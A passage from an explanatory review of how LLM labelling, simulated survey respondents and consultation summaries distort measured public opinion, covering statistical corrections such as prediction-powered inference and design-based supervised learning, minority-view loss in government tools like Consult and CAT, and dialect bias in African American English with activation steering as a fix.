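Suppose 40% of posts favour the closure, and the model recognises 90% of them but also counts 20% of the others as in favour. The measured share is then 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.48, or 48% instead of 40%. Collecting more posts doesn't help, because the mistakes grow in proportion to the number of posts. Changes over time also look smaller than they are. If true support rose by ten points to 50%, the measured share would rise by only seven, to 55%.

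The council might also compare posts in English with posts that mix English and another local language. Suppose support in the mixed-language posts is also 40%, but the model recognises only 75% of supporters there and wrongly counts 10% of the others as supporters. The measured share is then 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.36. The council would report a 12-point gap between two groups with equal support. Checking the model's accuracy would not expose this error, because the model labels 84% of posts correctly in both groups.

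Errors can also cancel out. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small open models label tweets that people had already labelled. The table compares the totals.

| Labels from | Tweets opposing abortion | Hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| People | 67.5% | 43.0% |
| Zephyr | 27.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 43.9% | 75.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 43.9% | 70.6% |

Zephyr's total for hateful tweets was exactly right, yet it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the others. The two errors cancelled out because 43% of the tweets in the collection were hateful. With the same error rates, Zephyr would label 28% of tweets as hateful in a collection where 10% were.

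### Which way do the errors lean?

In the abortion results, all three models moved tweets from "against" to the neutral label. Kotte calls this neutrality bias, and it makes the public look more moderate than it is. Most tweets in the sample were "against", so the test can't distinguish a reluctance to report strong opinions from a bias against conservative ones. Asking the models to reason first raised Mistral's figure to 53.9%, the best result of the four prompts tested, while adding language about safety and fairness lowered it to 37.1%. The sample had only 280 tweets, and the models were far smaller than today's leading ones.

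In a sentiment test by Debevc and colleagues, several of the larger models also underused the positive label on political topics. They missed many of the positive items, but the items they did label positive usually were. The test covered just 30 topics in all.

A much larger experiment isolated the effect of the politician's name. In *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025) inserted the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences from news reports. Seven models then judged, in six languages, whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the politician. One sentence, for example, described a politician with limited means who had helped to solve a conflict. The correct label for each sentence is the same whichever politician it names, and the researchers left out sentences that a new name would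 make false.

The answers changed with the politician's name in every combination of model and language. Models gave more positive labels to politicians of the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative ones to those of the right and far right. The bias was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. It was also stronger in the larger versions of Qwen and Llama than in the smaller ones, even though larger models were generally more accurate. A researcher who switches to a larger model to reduce errors could therefore get a more biased comparison between parties. Replacing real names with invented ones reduced the inconsistency and slightly improved accuracy in most cases.

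Country names can have the same effect. In *BIPOLAR* (2025), every model tested scored statements about Ukraine more positively than those about Russia, whether the event was good or bad.

Knowing which party an ambiguous sentence about immigration came from may help a reader interpret it, so using the party's name may improve the label on a single post. It is still a mistake in a study of whether parties talk about immigration differently, because the labels then partly reflect the model's assumptions about how the parties differ. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) found that adding an Austrian party's name to a statement made LLMs judge it more positively if the party was on the left and more negatively if it was on the right. Human coders leaned the same way, but the names of the two centre parties had a significant effect only on the LLMs.

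In German TikTok comments, the difference between parties in the rate of anti-immigrant comments depended on whether LLMs or people did the labelling. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), four LLM set-ups labelled between 24.9% and 37.6% of comments associated with the centre-right CDU/CSU as anti-immigrant, compared with 21.6% to 29.7% for the far-right AfD. All four gave the CDU/CSU the higher rate. In the 5,000 comments that crowdworkers labelled, the rate was roughly level across parties, at 19% to 26%, and was not higher for the CDU/CSU than for the AfD. The crowdworkers may have made mistakes too, but a researcher with only the LLM labels would have reported a difference between the parties that the human labels don't support.

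### Dialect, plain writing and language

The evidence on dialect is weaker for stance than for moderation. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models recognised a stance in tweets about three American politicians written in African American English (AAE) and in Standard American English. The average gap between the dialects was 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on the model. The data contained only 339 AAE tweets, spread over three politicians and two stances, so chance alone could produce gaps of several points. A separate audit of AAE, described in a later section, did find sentiment labels that changed with dialect.

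The same study found that the complexity of people's writing, measured by word and sentence length, had larger effects. Most of the five models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in simple posts than in complex ones, with a gap of up to 40 points for Mistral. A count based on those labels would understate opposition among people who write plainly. The five models, which included GPT-3.5, are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the test on current ones.

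Errors also vary between languages, but smaller languages don't always fare worse. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (2026) found that LLMs classified negative French product reviews better than positive ones, which would make French customers look unhappier than they are. The LLMs showed no such difference in Japanese. In *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges* (2025), combining several LLMs' answers brought sentiment errors below 1% on posts about South African government services in English, Sepedi and Setswana. Overall sentiment still differed between the languages, and it is unclear from the study whether this came from how people express themselves or from worse services in some communities.

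### Do wrong labels lead to wrong conclusions?

A study can reach the right conclusion with imperfect labels if the underlying pattern is strong enough. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*, model ratings of news broadcasts agreed with human raters about as closely as the raters agreed with one another. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) used labels of political news from both people and LLMs to test whether an article's tone towards its topic affected how left- or right-wing it seemed. On strongly partisan topics, all sets of labels showed an effect in the same direction. On elections and campaigns, the human labels showed no significant effect, but the labels from two LLMs without extra training did.

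In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. Even the best models' labels led to a different conclusion from the human labels in about 31% of cases, and the smallest models' labels did so in half. The models' labels more often hid a real difference than produced a false one. Errors were most common when a result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and careful prompt-writing had almost no effect on the error rate.

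The same flexibility lets a dishonest researcher choose a result. By picking among the models and a handful of reworded prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where none existed and reverse the direction of 68.3% of the real differences. In their tests, stronger models carried less risk, though no model was free of it, so the 31% may be lower for the models of late 2026.

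### Correcting the count by hand

The repair begins with people labelling a random sample of the same posts. Comparing their labels with the model's gives estimates of TPR and FPR, and rearranging the earlier formula recovers the true share:

p = (measured share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.40.

The accuracy of the corrected share depends on the accuracy of the estimated error rates. If a small sample put the FPR at 0.25 instead of 0.20, the corrected share would be 35%. The correction also becomes unstable as TPR and FPR approach each other, and it fails when they are equal because the labels then contain no information about stance.

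Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids the division. To estimate a share, it takes the model's figure for all the posts and adds the average difference between the human and model labels in the sample. If people find 40% support in the sample and the model finds 48%, the correction is −8 points, so a model figure of 48% for all the posts becomes 40%. A more general version corrects the results of a regression, the standard method for estimating how an outcome varies with traits such as age or party.

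Design-based supervised learning (DSL), which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, applies a correction to each post. First it trains a small statistical model on the hand-labelled posts to predict the human label from the LLM's label and other known facts. It then replaces the label of every post with

Ỹ = ĝ + (R / π)(Y − ĝ),

where ĝ is the predicted label, Y is the human label, R is 1 if a person labelled the post and 0 if not, and π is the probability that the researcher would select that post for hand-labelling.

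If people label a random 100 of 10,000 posts, π is 0.01, so each error they find counts 100 times to account for similar errors in the posts nobody checked. Suppose the prediction for a post is 0.8 and a person finds that the post isn't in favour. Its corrected value is 0.8 + 100 × (0 − 0.8) = −79.2. That value makes no sense as a label for one post, but the average over all posts comes out right. DSL can therefore correct a percentage or a comparison, but it can't be used to find out what a particular resident thinks.

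### What the corrections assume and cost

Neither method requires the LLM to be accurate. Basic PPI needs a random sample from the same collection of posts, and error rates from a published benchmark can't replace it. DSL lets researchers sample some posts more heavily than others, as long as every post has a known, nonzero chance of selection. It also requires the whole collection to be available at the start. Both methods treat the human labels as correct.

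The benefit can be large even with few hand labels. Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 17 sets of texts, with 100 hand labels each. In one set, about misinformation, the LLM labelled 77.6% of the texts correctly, but its raw total was off by 9 points. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true figure 95% of the time. The intervals calculated from the LLM's labels alone contained it in 0.6% of trials, compared with 96.2% when DSL was used.

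Most of that improvement came from the hand labels. Using those 100 labels alone gave a typical error of 5.0 points, compared with 4.3 when DSL combined them with the LLM's labels. Adding the LLM's labels therefore helped about as much as adding 35 more hand labels would have. On a toxicity task where the LLM was right 56.6% of the time, the LLM's labels reduced the typical error only from 5.0 to 4.9 points.

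Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, using four datasets and four models. Both methods beat hand labels alone on average. DSL usually made better use of the labels, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than both PPI and hand labels alone, and the researchers could not explain why. The corrections were unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. The researchers needed more labels than Egami and colleagues did to estimate a single share, perhaps because they were estimating five regression coefficients at once.

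Plain PPI can be less precise than hand labels alone when the model's labels are poor. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adapting to the quality of the model's predictions. All corrections still require enough human labels. In tests by Baumann and colleagues, uncorrected labels produced many false discoveries. Corrections reduced these to the expected level but raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

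People also mislabel posts. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have ordinary coders label a random sample of posts, and an expert reviews a random part of that sample. They use the expert's decisions to adjust the coders' labels, then use the adjusted labels to correct the model's labels. In their experiments, this method cut the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the labels the expert had reviewed. The expert must review some posts on which the coders agreed, because two coders can make the same mistake.

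An expert can also miss what the coders miss. If nobody involved recognises a minority's way of expressing opposition, the corrected figure will reproduce their misreading. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes combining several imperfect measurements when no trusted labels exist. But models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

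### When does each group need its own error rates?

One random sample of the whole collection is enough for a single overall figure, even if the model labels some groups' opinions less accurately than others'. The sample contains each group in its true proportion, so the average error rates give each group the right weight.

Comparing groups requires separate error rates for each one. Suppose half the clinic posts are in English and half are in mixed language. The average TPR is then 0.825 and the average FPR is 0.15. Correcting both groups with these averages changes the measured 48% to 49% and the measured 36% to 31%, which widens the false gap from 12 points to 18. Correcting each group with its own rates brings both figures back to 40%.

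The same applies to comparisons over time if the mix of writers or the way they write changes. Error rates measured before an election may not hold after it, when people have new slogans and new targets for sarcasm.

Estimating separate rates requires more hand labels, because each group needs enough of its own. A random sample of 200 posts would contain about four from a group that wrote 2% of the total. DSL lets the researcher select more posts from that group and then adjusts for the oversampling. The researcher must first know or estimate which group wrote each post, and a dialect classifier can get that wrong too.

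### Predicting opinions instead of reading them

Some researchers ask a model to answer a survey as if it were a particular person, instead of analysing posts. These simulated respondents cost far less than real ones. In an influential 2023 study, Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3 could approximate the political attitudes of different social groups, but later results have been less encouraging.

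Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, gave six models personas that specified age, sex, country, education and social class. The models answered 15 questions from the World Values Survey as people from Argentina, Britain, China and the United States. Their average answers differed significantly from the human averages in 94.4% of comparisons. Even a small difference can be significant in a large survey, so the researchers also ran a more informative test, which compared the models with randomly drawn real respondents to see whose average was closer to the true average. One respondent came closer than the models 47.5% of the time, two respondents did so 60.8% of the time, and 16 did so more than 86% of the time.

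Simulated answers also vary too little. Boelaert and colleagues (2024), cited by Ivetta and colleagues, found that models' answers cluster more closely than real people's. This is probably because a persona contains only a few facts, and a model tends to give the most typical answer for someone who fits them, even though real people with the same age, sex and education disagree. If 60% of a group supports a policy and the model gives the likeliest answer for every member, the simulated survey reports 100% support. On a ten-point scale, a model that always answers 5 or 6 could match the average of a country split between 1 and 10 without showing the division.

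This problem now affects human surveys too. Ivetta and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which about 34% of participants said they used AI tools to help answer survey questions.

### Model-written comments on American rules

US federal agencies must publish most proposed rules, invite comments from anyone and answer the significant comments. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million of these comments from 2016 to 2026. They gave five models 558 of the proposed rules, asked how each rule should change, and compared the models' claims with 43,371 claims that people had made. The table shows how the claims from GPT-5 mini, an OpenAI model, differed from the human ones.

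| Type of claim | GPT-5 mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural argument | 60.3% | 15.7% |
| Argument from values | 4.5% | 26.6% |
| Personal experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Asks for the proposal to be modified | 85.9% | 43.8% |
| Opposes the proposal outright | 5.1% | 30.4% |

People's comments rarely mentioned personal experience, and the model's comments almost never did. An agency that used such comments to anticipate the public's reaction would expect one objector for about every six there actually were. The models' comments also covered 78% to 99% of a proposal's provisions, while people's comments covered 46%.

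Only 18% to 30% of the models' claims matched one that a person had made about the same rule. Their style and framing of arguments matched 65% to 82% of the time, so a comment could sound authentic without containing anyone's view. The basic prompt asked for feedback on the rule rather than a forecast of what people would write, which may explain part of the mismatch. But assigning the models seven different stakeholder personas raised the share of matching claims by at most about two percentage points.

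When a model and a person addressed the same point, most models agreed with government commenters most often and with labour unions least often. Llama 3.3 70B agreed with 47% of government claims and 26% of union claims. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model tested, which agreed with 68% of industry claims and 61% of union claims. Unions' positions were also less popular among human commenters. About three-quarters of the unions' claims concerned safety, compared with 6% of the models' claims. The models still agreed less with unions when Spangher and colleagues told them to write as labour advocates.

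## Do summaries of public comments leave minority views out?

If a summary of the clinic consultation leaves out an objection, hand labels can't restore it, though they can correct a biased count of opinions.

Governments already use LLMs for this work. The UK government runs about 600 consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, and its Incubator for AI has built a tool called Consult to analyse them. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool on a live Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a larger test, on plans to reform disability benefits. The UK Department for Transport's own tool, CAT, had analysed 200,000 responses by the time of the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). In the United States, at least seven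 federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments on draft rules, according to Spangher and colleagues. LLMs could also help facilitators of citizens' assemblies, who have to sum up long discussions as they go.

When officials use Consult or CAT to analyse public comments, a view can disappear at any of three steps. First, the tool generates a list of themes from all the responses to a question, and officials edit and approve the list. An LLM then matches each response to the themes it contains. Finally, officials write the summary themselves from the resulting counts and a selection of quotations.

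### How a view gets lost

A summary with room for ten points will usually cover the ten most common views and leave out rarer ones. Rare views can also be lost when they are merged into a broader theme. Consult's proposed themes included a single one for "all protected characteristics", meaning traits such as age and disability that equality law covers. The Scottish officials split it up so that they could see each characteristic separately. Under the single theme, an objection about disabled people would have been counted only as a general equality concern.

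Summaries also make the wording of comments milder. When the Scottish officials edited themes, an engineer used Consult to keep the tone neutral. Neutral labels are easier to work with, but "my mother will die waiting for an ambulance" and "the bus takes longer" could both fall under "concerns about access". Models also often make less use of text in the middle of a long input, so a comment's position can affect whether the summary reflects it.

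Any summariser, human or machine, has to compress its input, and some minority views are lost for that reason. Compression is enough to explain why a model drops a view held by 4% of commenters and keeps one held by 40%. To detect a bias learned in training, a tester would compare views that are equally common, equally clear and similarly placed in the input. If the model regularly keeps left-wing views held by 4% of commenters and drops comparable right-wing views, it has an inherited bias. Compression can still be unfair in its effects, since a group that is small in every consultation loses out every time.

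### What happened to 3,000 opinions

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how well summaries preserve individual opinions. For their dataset, DeliberationBank, they collected written opinions from 3,000 Americans, 300 for each of ten questions. Half the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and the rest were open-ended, such as how AI had changed people's lives.

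Five models summarised batches of these opinions, producing 750 summaries. A separate group of 4,500 people each wrote down their own opinion, then rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective (which the researchers call representativeness), how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. Each person also compared the summary with a second one.

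To test 18 models on all the opinions, the researchers trained a small judge model on 3,600 of these sets of ratings. It reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the scores that person would give. The gap for a minority is then

gap = average representativeness for everyone else − average representativeness for the minority.

The judge's scores run from 0 to 1, and one point on the five-point rating scale equals 0.125 after rescaling.

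Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two of the questions and asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US. They counted those who answered "yes" as the minority and compared them with those who answered "no" or "I'm not sure". Every model's summaries represented the minority less well than the other group. The gap reached 0.08 on Donald Trump's tariffs, or about two-thirds of a rating point, but was only about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. Zhu and colleagues attribute the larger gap to how few people reported a minority view on tariffs.

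People can misjudge how common their opinions are, so the researchers also tried a definition of a minority opinion that didn't rely on self-reports. On all ten questions, they used software to pick out the opinions whose text was least like the rest. These scored 0.036 lower on average, compared with a difference of 0.001 for randomly chosen groups of the same size. The gap was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model.

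The gap is therefore not due to chance, but it averages less than a third of a rating point. Much of it probably comes from compression, since almost any short summary would represent an unusual opinion less well, and models from six developers all produced gaps of about the same size. Without human-written summaries of the same opinions, the study can't show how much of the gap is avoidable. The judge may also contribute. Its representativeness scores correlated with people's own ratings at only about 0.5, and if it is worse at recognising unusually worded opinions in a summary, it would exaggerate the gap.

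### Why a chatbot can't certify a summary as fair

When Zhu and colleagues tested whether ordinary LLMs could replace human ratings of a summary's fairness, the LLMs' approval was weak evidence that the people concerned would feel represented. On the 900 sets of ratings kept back for testing, the LLMs' correlation with human raters stayed below 0.4 on every measure. The best LLM averaged about 0.20 overall, against 0.48 for the small judge trained for the task. No judge could reach 1, because two people with the same opinion may rate a summary differently. The LLMs tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

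Standard software for scoring summaries has a different weakness. It compares the whole summary with the whole debate, so it doesn't measure how well each speaker is represented. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) illustrates this with an invented debate in which John wants to spend more money on doughnuts, Paul thinks that is a waste, and Ringo would rather buy pastries. Cunningham and colleagues instead had a model reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, then compared it with what that person had said.

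| Summary of the debate | Whole-text score | Speaker-by-speaker score |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| John's and Paul's views swapped | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Ringo left out | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Accurate paraphrase | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The whole-text score is higher for a summary that omits Ringo than for an accurate paraphrase that includes him. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) likewise cites evidence that systems may suppress minority views even when their summaries are similar in meaning.

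### Order, party and language

Cunningham and colleagues applied their method to five models' summaries of 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006. Anthropic's two Claude models represented early speakers best, while the small models Gemma 3 and Phi-4 favoured those at the end and left out many in the middle. Speaking order had the least effect on GPT-5's summaries. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference.

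Input order seems to matter less in summaries of consultations than in summaries of parliamentary debates. Zhu and colleagues list sensitivity to input order among their findings, but their detailed test of GPT-5 mini and a Qwen model, on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, found no consistent advantage for comments in any part of the list. The two studies needn't conflict, because an opinion in the middle of a long list of short comments probably appears elsewhere too, whereas a parliamentary speaker is covered only if the summary includes their speech.

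The parliamentary study also comes closest to showing a learned political bias. After allowing for speaking order, Cunningham and colleagues found that summaries represented speakers from left-of-centre parties more accurately, mainly because they left out less of what those speakers said. The study cites earlier work that found a similar bias in older models' summaries of social media opinions. But nobody gave the models the same speech under different party labels, so left-of-centre speakers may have made speeches that were easier to summarise.

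Speakers of languages with less digital text also fared worse. The cause is uncertain, because the gap remained when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. Those translations may have lost some of the meaning, and the scoring software may handle these languages poorly.

### Are human analysts any better?

People don't necessarily read everything. Analysts usually draw up their list of themes from a sample, and the Department for Transport's guidance recommends 100 to 200 responses. The chance that a view held by a share f of respondents is missing from a random sample of n is about

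(1 − f)ⁿ.

A random sample of 100 responses has a 37% chance of missing a view held by 1% of respondents, and a sample of 200 has a 13% chance. Consult and CAT process every response, which removes this particular risk.

However, a tool can read a view and still not list it. In a test on 11 questions, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes (75%) that human analysts had identified independently. Half of CAT's themes matched none of the human ones. The test doesn't show whether these were inventions, points the analysts thought too minor to list, or real views they had missed. In live use, CAT's list contained 90% of the final themes, but this is a weaker test because officials made the final list by editing CAT's.

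The disability benefits test compared Consult with people on the next step, matching responses to themes. All the reviewers started with Consult's answer on the screen. They checked 70,738 responses and left Consult's answer unchanged for 73% of them, whereas two reviewers checking the same responses gave identical answers only 65% of the time. The Incubator for AI concludes that Consult was closer to the reviewers than they were to each other. But two people who each correct about a quarter of the answers, though not the same quarter, will disagree with each other more often than either disagrees with Consult, even if every correction is justified.

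A test on a review of the water industry has a similar flaw. Government Technology's *AI tool helping to save taxpayers' money* reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. The comparison favours Consult because it could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

### Where the evaluations lose sight of rare views

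The headline results of these evaluations mostly concern common themes. When the Incubator for AI checked whether Consult's mistakes changed the ranking of themes in the benefits consultation, it excluded any theme found in fewer than 5% of responses. This was sensible because a few responses can move a rare theme several places, but the result doesn't measure how well Consult captures minority views.

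In the same evaluation, reviewers added themes to responses almost three times as often as they removed them, so where they disagreed with Consult, it had usually left something out. They also marked 4.5% of responses, roughly 3,200, as making a point that no listed theme covered. This rate was almost identical for disabled respondents (4.41%) and non-disabled ones (4.39%), which suggests that the themes covered both groups about equally well. It doesn't show how a small group would fare, because disabled respondents outnumbered non-disabled ones by about five to one, judging from the margins of error.

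In the Scottish test, reviewers applied the label "Other", meaning a reason not on the list, 793 times, while Consult applied it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", because they could see a reason that Consult had missed.

The model did not cause all of the list's omissions. The reviewers sometimes used "Other" by mistake or for responses that were merely negative. In hindsight, they felt that Consult's first, longer list had covered most of the missing reasons, and that they should have changed its themes less. Consult and the officials therefore lost most of those reasons while shortening the list.

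### How much space should a rare view get?

If 70% of commenters support closing a clinic and 10% oppose it because of wheelchair access, a summary that gives each view one paragraph includes both but makes them look equally common. *WARP* (2026), a paper on summaries of community opinion, includes a fairness test that instructs the judging model to treat such equal weight as misleading. A model instructed only to look for minority views might rate that summary above one that reflects the difference in support.

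Proportions matter when readers want to know how common a view is among respondents, but they don't show how common it is among the public, because people choose whether to respond. The Department for Transport also notes that a more common theme isn't necessarily more important to a decision. If a council is consulting on closing a clinic, one comment pointing out that the replacement has no lift may be more useful to the council than 500 that say "keep it open". A summary can state how common each view is and list the distinct arguments separately, however few people made them.

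Alongside its main themes, CAT extracts "golden insights", rare points that may matter for policy. Officials kept most of them, and 90% of the 749 insights on the final lists came from CAT. No blind test checked which rare points CAT had missed. The approach also lets officials decide which unusual objections deserve attention, and some of those objections may be inconvenient for their department.

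### Keeping minority views in the summary

Summarising in stages can reduce the effect of order. Cunningham and colleagues had each model first extract the issues, positions, arguments and proposals from every speech separately, and then combine them. This made coverage more even with all five models. For Claude Sonnet 4, their estimates imply that the earliest speakers lost a little coverage and those in the middle gained a larger amount. Differences between parties and languages remained. CAT uses a simpler precaution against order effects: it shuffles the responses and analyses them several times.

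Prompts can help summaries represent rare opinions, although simply asking for equal attention failed. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) found in *REFER* that prompts framed around how frequently opinions occur made summaries fairer, especially with larger models.

Another approach is to summarise each group's comments separately. CAT can draw up separate themes for supporters and opponents, or for organisations and members of the public. If the council did this for wheelchair users, their most common objection could appear in the summary even if few other people raised it. But the council would need to know which respondents used wheelchairs, and the summary could still leave out a minority view among them. Polis, an online discussion platform, groups participants by how they vote on one another's statements, so it doesn't need to ask about their identity.

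Generative social choice, a 2023 proposal that Zhu and colleagues cite, guarantees space to groups without defining them in advance. It produces a short list of statements instead of a single summary. If n people comment and the list has room for k statements, any n/k people who share a view should have a statement that represents them, so 1,000 commenters and five statements would give a threshold of 200 people. In a simple version, a model writes a statement that 200 people would strongly endorse, sets those people aside, and repeats the process with the rest. The guarantee doesn't extend to a group of 100 unless the list grows to ten statements. It also depends on the model correctly predicting who would endorse each statement. The poor results of LLM judges are a reason to check those predictions with the commenters.

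If each claim in a summary links to the comments behind it, readers can catch distortions and inventions. Consult's dashboard lets officials read the original responses. The Scottish reviewers asked for more examples per theme, so the team raised the number from three to ten. But these links can't reveal a comment that the summary ignores. To find omissions, someone has to start from each comment and look for its point in the summary, as Cunningham and colleagues did for each speaker. A model can first pick out the comments that seem to have no match. Because models are unreliable at this, people should read those comments and also a random sample of the ones the model marked as covered. The council could also send the draft to some commenters and ask whether their point is in it.

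## Does a model that rewrites or explains posts change the conversation?

Some platforms use models that can reword a user's post before anyone reads it or explain the post to readers. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered members a button for improving their drafts, but it dropped the feature in 2026. X has an "Explain this post" button that uses xAI's model Grok to add background to other people's posts. If the woman from the town meeting had used a rewriting tool, her neighbours might have read a complaint that no longer sounded like her, or that argued something slightly different.

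### Does the writer's dialect survive?

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests whether models continue a text in the dialect it began in. The researchers took 17,479 tweets in African American English (AAE) and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash translate each one into Standard American English (SAE) and then back into AAE, to check whether the meaning had survived. Three native speakers of AAE reviewed 2,000 of the resulting sets of texts.

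Next, the researchers split each tweet and its translation in two. They gave six open models a beginning in one dialect and asked them to pick the better of two endings, one in each dialect. One beginning was "But I ain't doing no dishes", and the endings were "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". Five of the six models picked the SAE ending. The table shows how often each model did so across the collection.

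| Model | SAE ending chosen after an SAE beginning | SAE ending chosen after an AAE beginning |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 79.9% | 69.6% |
| Phi-4 | 79.1% | 59.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 71.0% | 56.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.0% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.3% | 36.6% |

Four models usually switched to SAE when the writer had begun in AAE. Gemma 3 mostly kept to the writer's dialect, and DeepSeek's model chose each dialect about half the time. Because "best" in the question could suggest "most correct", the researchers also asked for the ending that was most consistent in style. The same four models still chose SAE between 50.8% and 62.7% of the time.

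All six models also assigned higher probabilities to the SAE endings, but they could do this without treating AAE as a mistake. A language model wrote the SAE versions, which probably makes them easy for other models to predict, while the original tweets contain spellings such as "Fone" and "Upp" that are hard to predict.

The multiple-choice figures depend on where the researchers cut the tweets. With a different cut, Phi-4 chose the AAE ending after an AAE beginning 60.1% of the time instead of 40.1%. The researchers explain that with this cut, the SAE ending often repeated or skipped words at the join, so the models could reject it for reasons unrelated to dialect. Several models seem to drift towards SAE, but the test doesn't reliably measure how often.

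In every model, the preference for SAE was strongest for tweets with dialectal sentence structure, especially negative concord, where two or more negative words express a single negation, as in "ain't nobody". Features such as "finna" (about to) and the habitual "be" in "he be working" had smaller effects.

The models in this test continued a text, whereas LinkedIn's button rewrote one. A tool that people ask to polish their writing might well remove more of the dialect, which users may not want. Basoah and colleagues (2025), whom the researchers cite, found that Black users consider such corrections hurtful, and Sandoval and colleagues (2025) found that these users want to choose when a model writes in AAE.

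### The same tweet can get a different sentiment label

The researchers also had the six models label every tweet as positive, negative or neutral. The label differed between the AAE original and its SAE translation for 15% of pairs with Gemma 3 and 53% with Llama. The other models fell in between.

Some of these changes are unrelated to dialect. Llama and DeepSeek's model often gave different labels to a tweet and its back-translation, although both were in AAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* therefore includes a second count, limited to tweets where the model gave both AAE versions the same label and the native speakers found the back-translation natural. The labels still differed between dialects for 13% to 48% of these tweets, depending on the model. A model that labels inconsistently will sometimes give the two AAE versions the same label by chance, so Gemma's 13% is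 firmer evidence of a dialect effect than Llama's 48%.

These rates don't show which way the labels moved, but results from a small sentiment classifier that the researchers used to check the translations offer a hint. It labelled 4,440 of the SAE versions positive, compared with 3,392 of the AAE originals. Either the classifier missed some of the positive feeling in the AAE tweets, or Gemini made them more cheerful when it translated them. In the first case, a council using such a classifier would underestimate how content its AAE-speaking residents are.

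### Steering a model back towards the writer's dialect

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. Activation steering changes some of these numbers while the model is running, so it requires no retraining.

The researchers first ran 7,000 pairs of AAE and SAE beginnings through each model. They subtracted the SAE activations from the AAE ones and averaged the differences, which gave them, for each layer, a direction pointing from SAE towards AAE. To find the layers that mattered most, they took 1,200 other tweets and added random noise to the model's representation of the AAE features. They then restored the original activations one layer at a time and selected the four layers where this did most to bring back a preference for AAE endings. Whenever the steered model runs, software changes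 the activations of those four layers:

h′ = h + βwv,

where h is the layer's usual activations, v is its direction, w is a weight that is larger for more important layers, and β sets the overall strength.

On 2,000 new pairs, steering raised the share of AAE endings chosen after AAE beginnings by 18 to 24 percentage points, to between 50% and 66%. LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute, raised it by 6 to 12 points. Steering changed the models' choices after SAE beginnings by less than 3 points. It also made the sentiment labels more consistent, although the best steered models still changed the label for 14% of pairs.

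The size of the improvement is more reliable than the starting point. Without steering, Gemma 3 chose AAE endings 42.9% of the time on these pairs, compared with 63.4% in the main test. The researchers warn against comparing results from different parts of the collection, but a 20-point gap is hard to explain by the choice of tweets.

Three native AAE speakers then compared how steered and unsteered models continued 200 AAE openings, without knowing which model had produced each continuation. The steered version matched the writer's dialect better in 73.0% of their judgements, and the unsteered version did in 9.8%. They also flagged 35.2% of the unsteered continuations as exaggerated or stereotyped AAE, against 5.1% of the steered ones. Unsteered models may therefore imitate the dialect badly when they don't drop it, which would fit with Deas and colleagues having found imitation AAE in training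 data. The judges belonged to the research team, so the comparison needs repeating with outside judges.

Too much steering can start to impose AAE on people who aren't writing in it. At the highest strength tested, Phi-4 picked SAE endings after SAE beginnings only 68% of the time, down from 89%. Reversing the direction would push AAE writers towards SAE instead. The method also requires access to a model's activations, so a platform could use it on an open model it runs itself but not on a closed model it rents.

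### Does the writer's argument survive?

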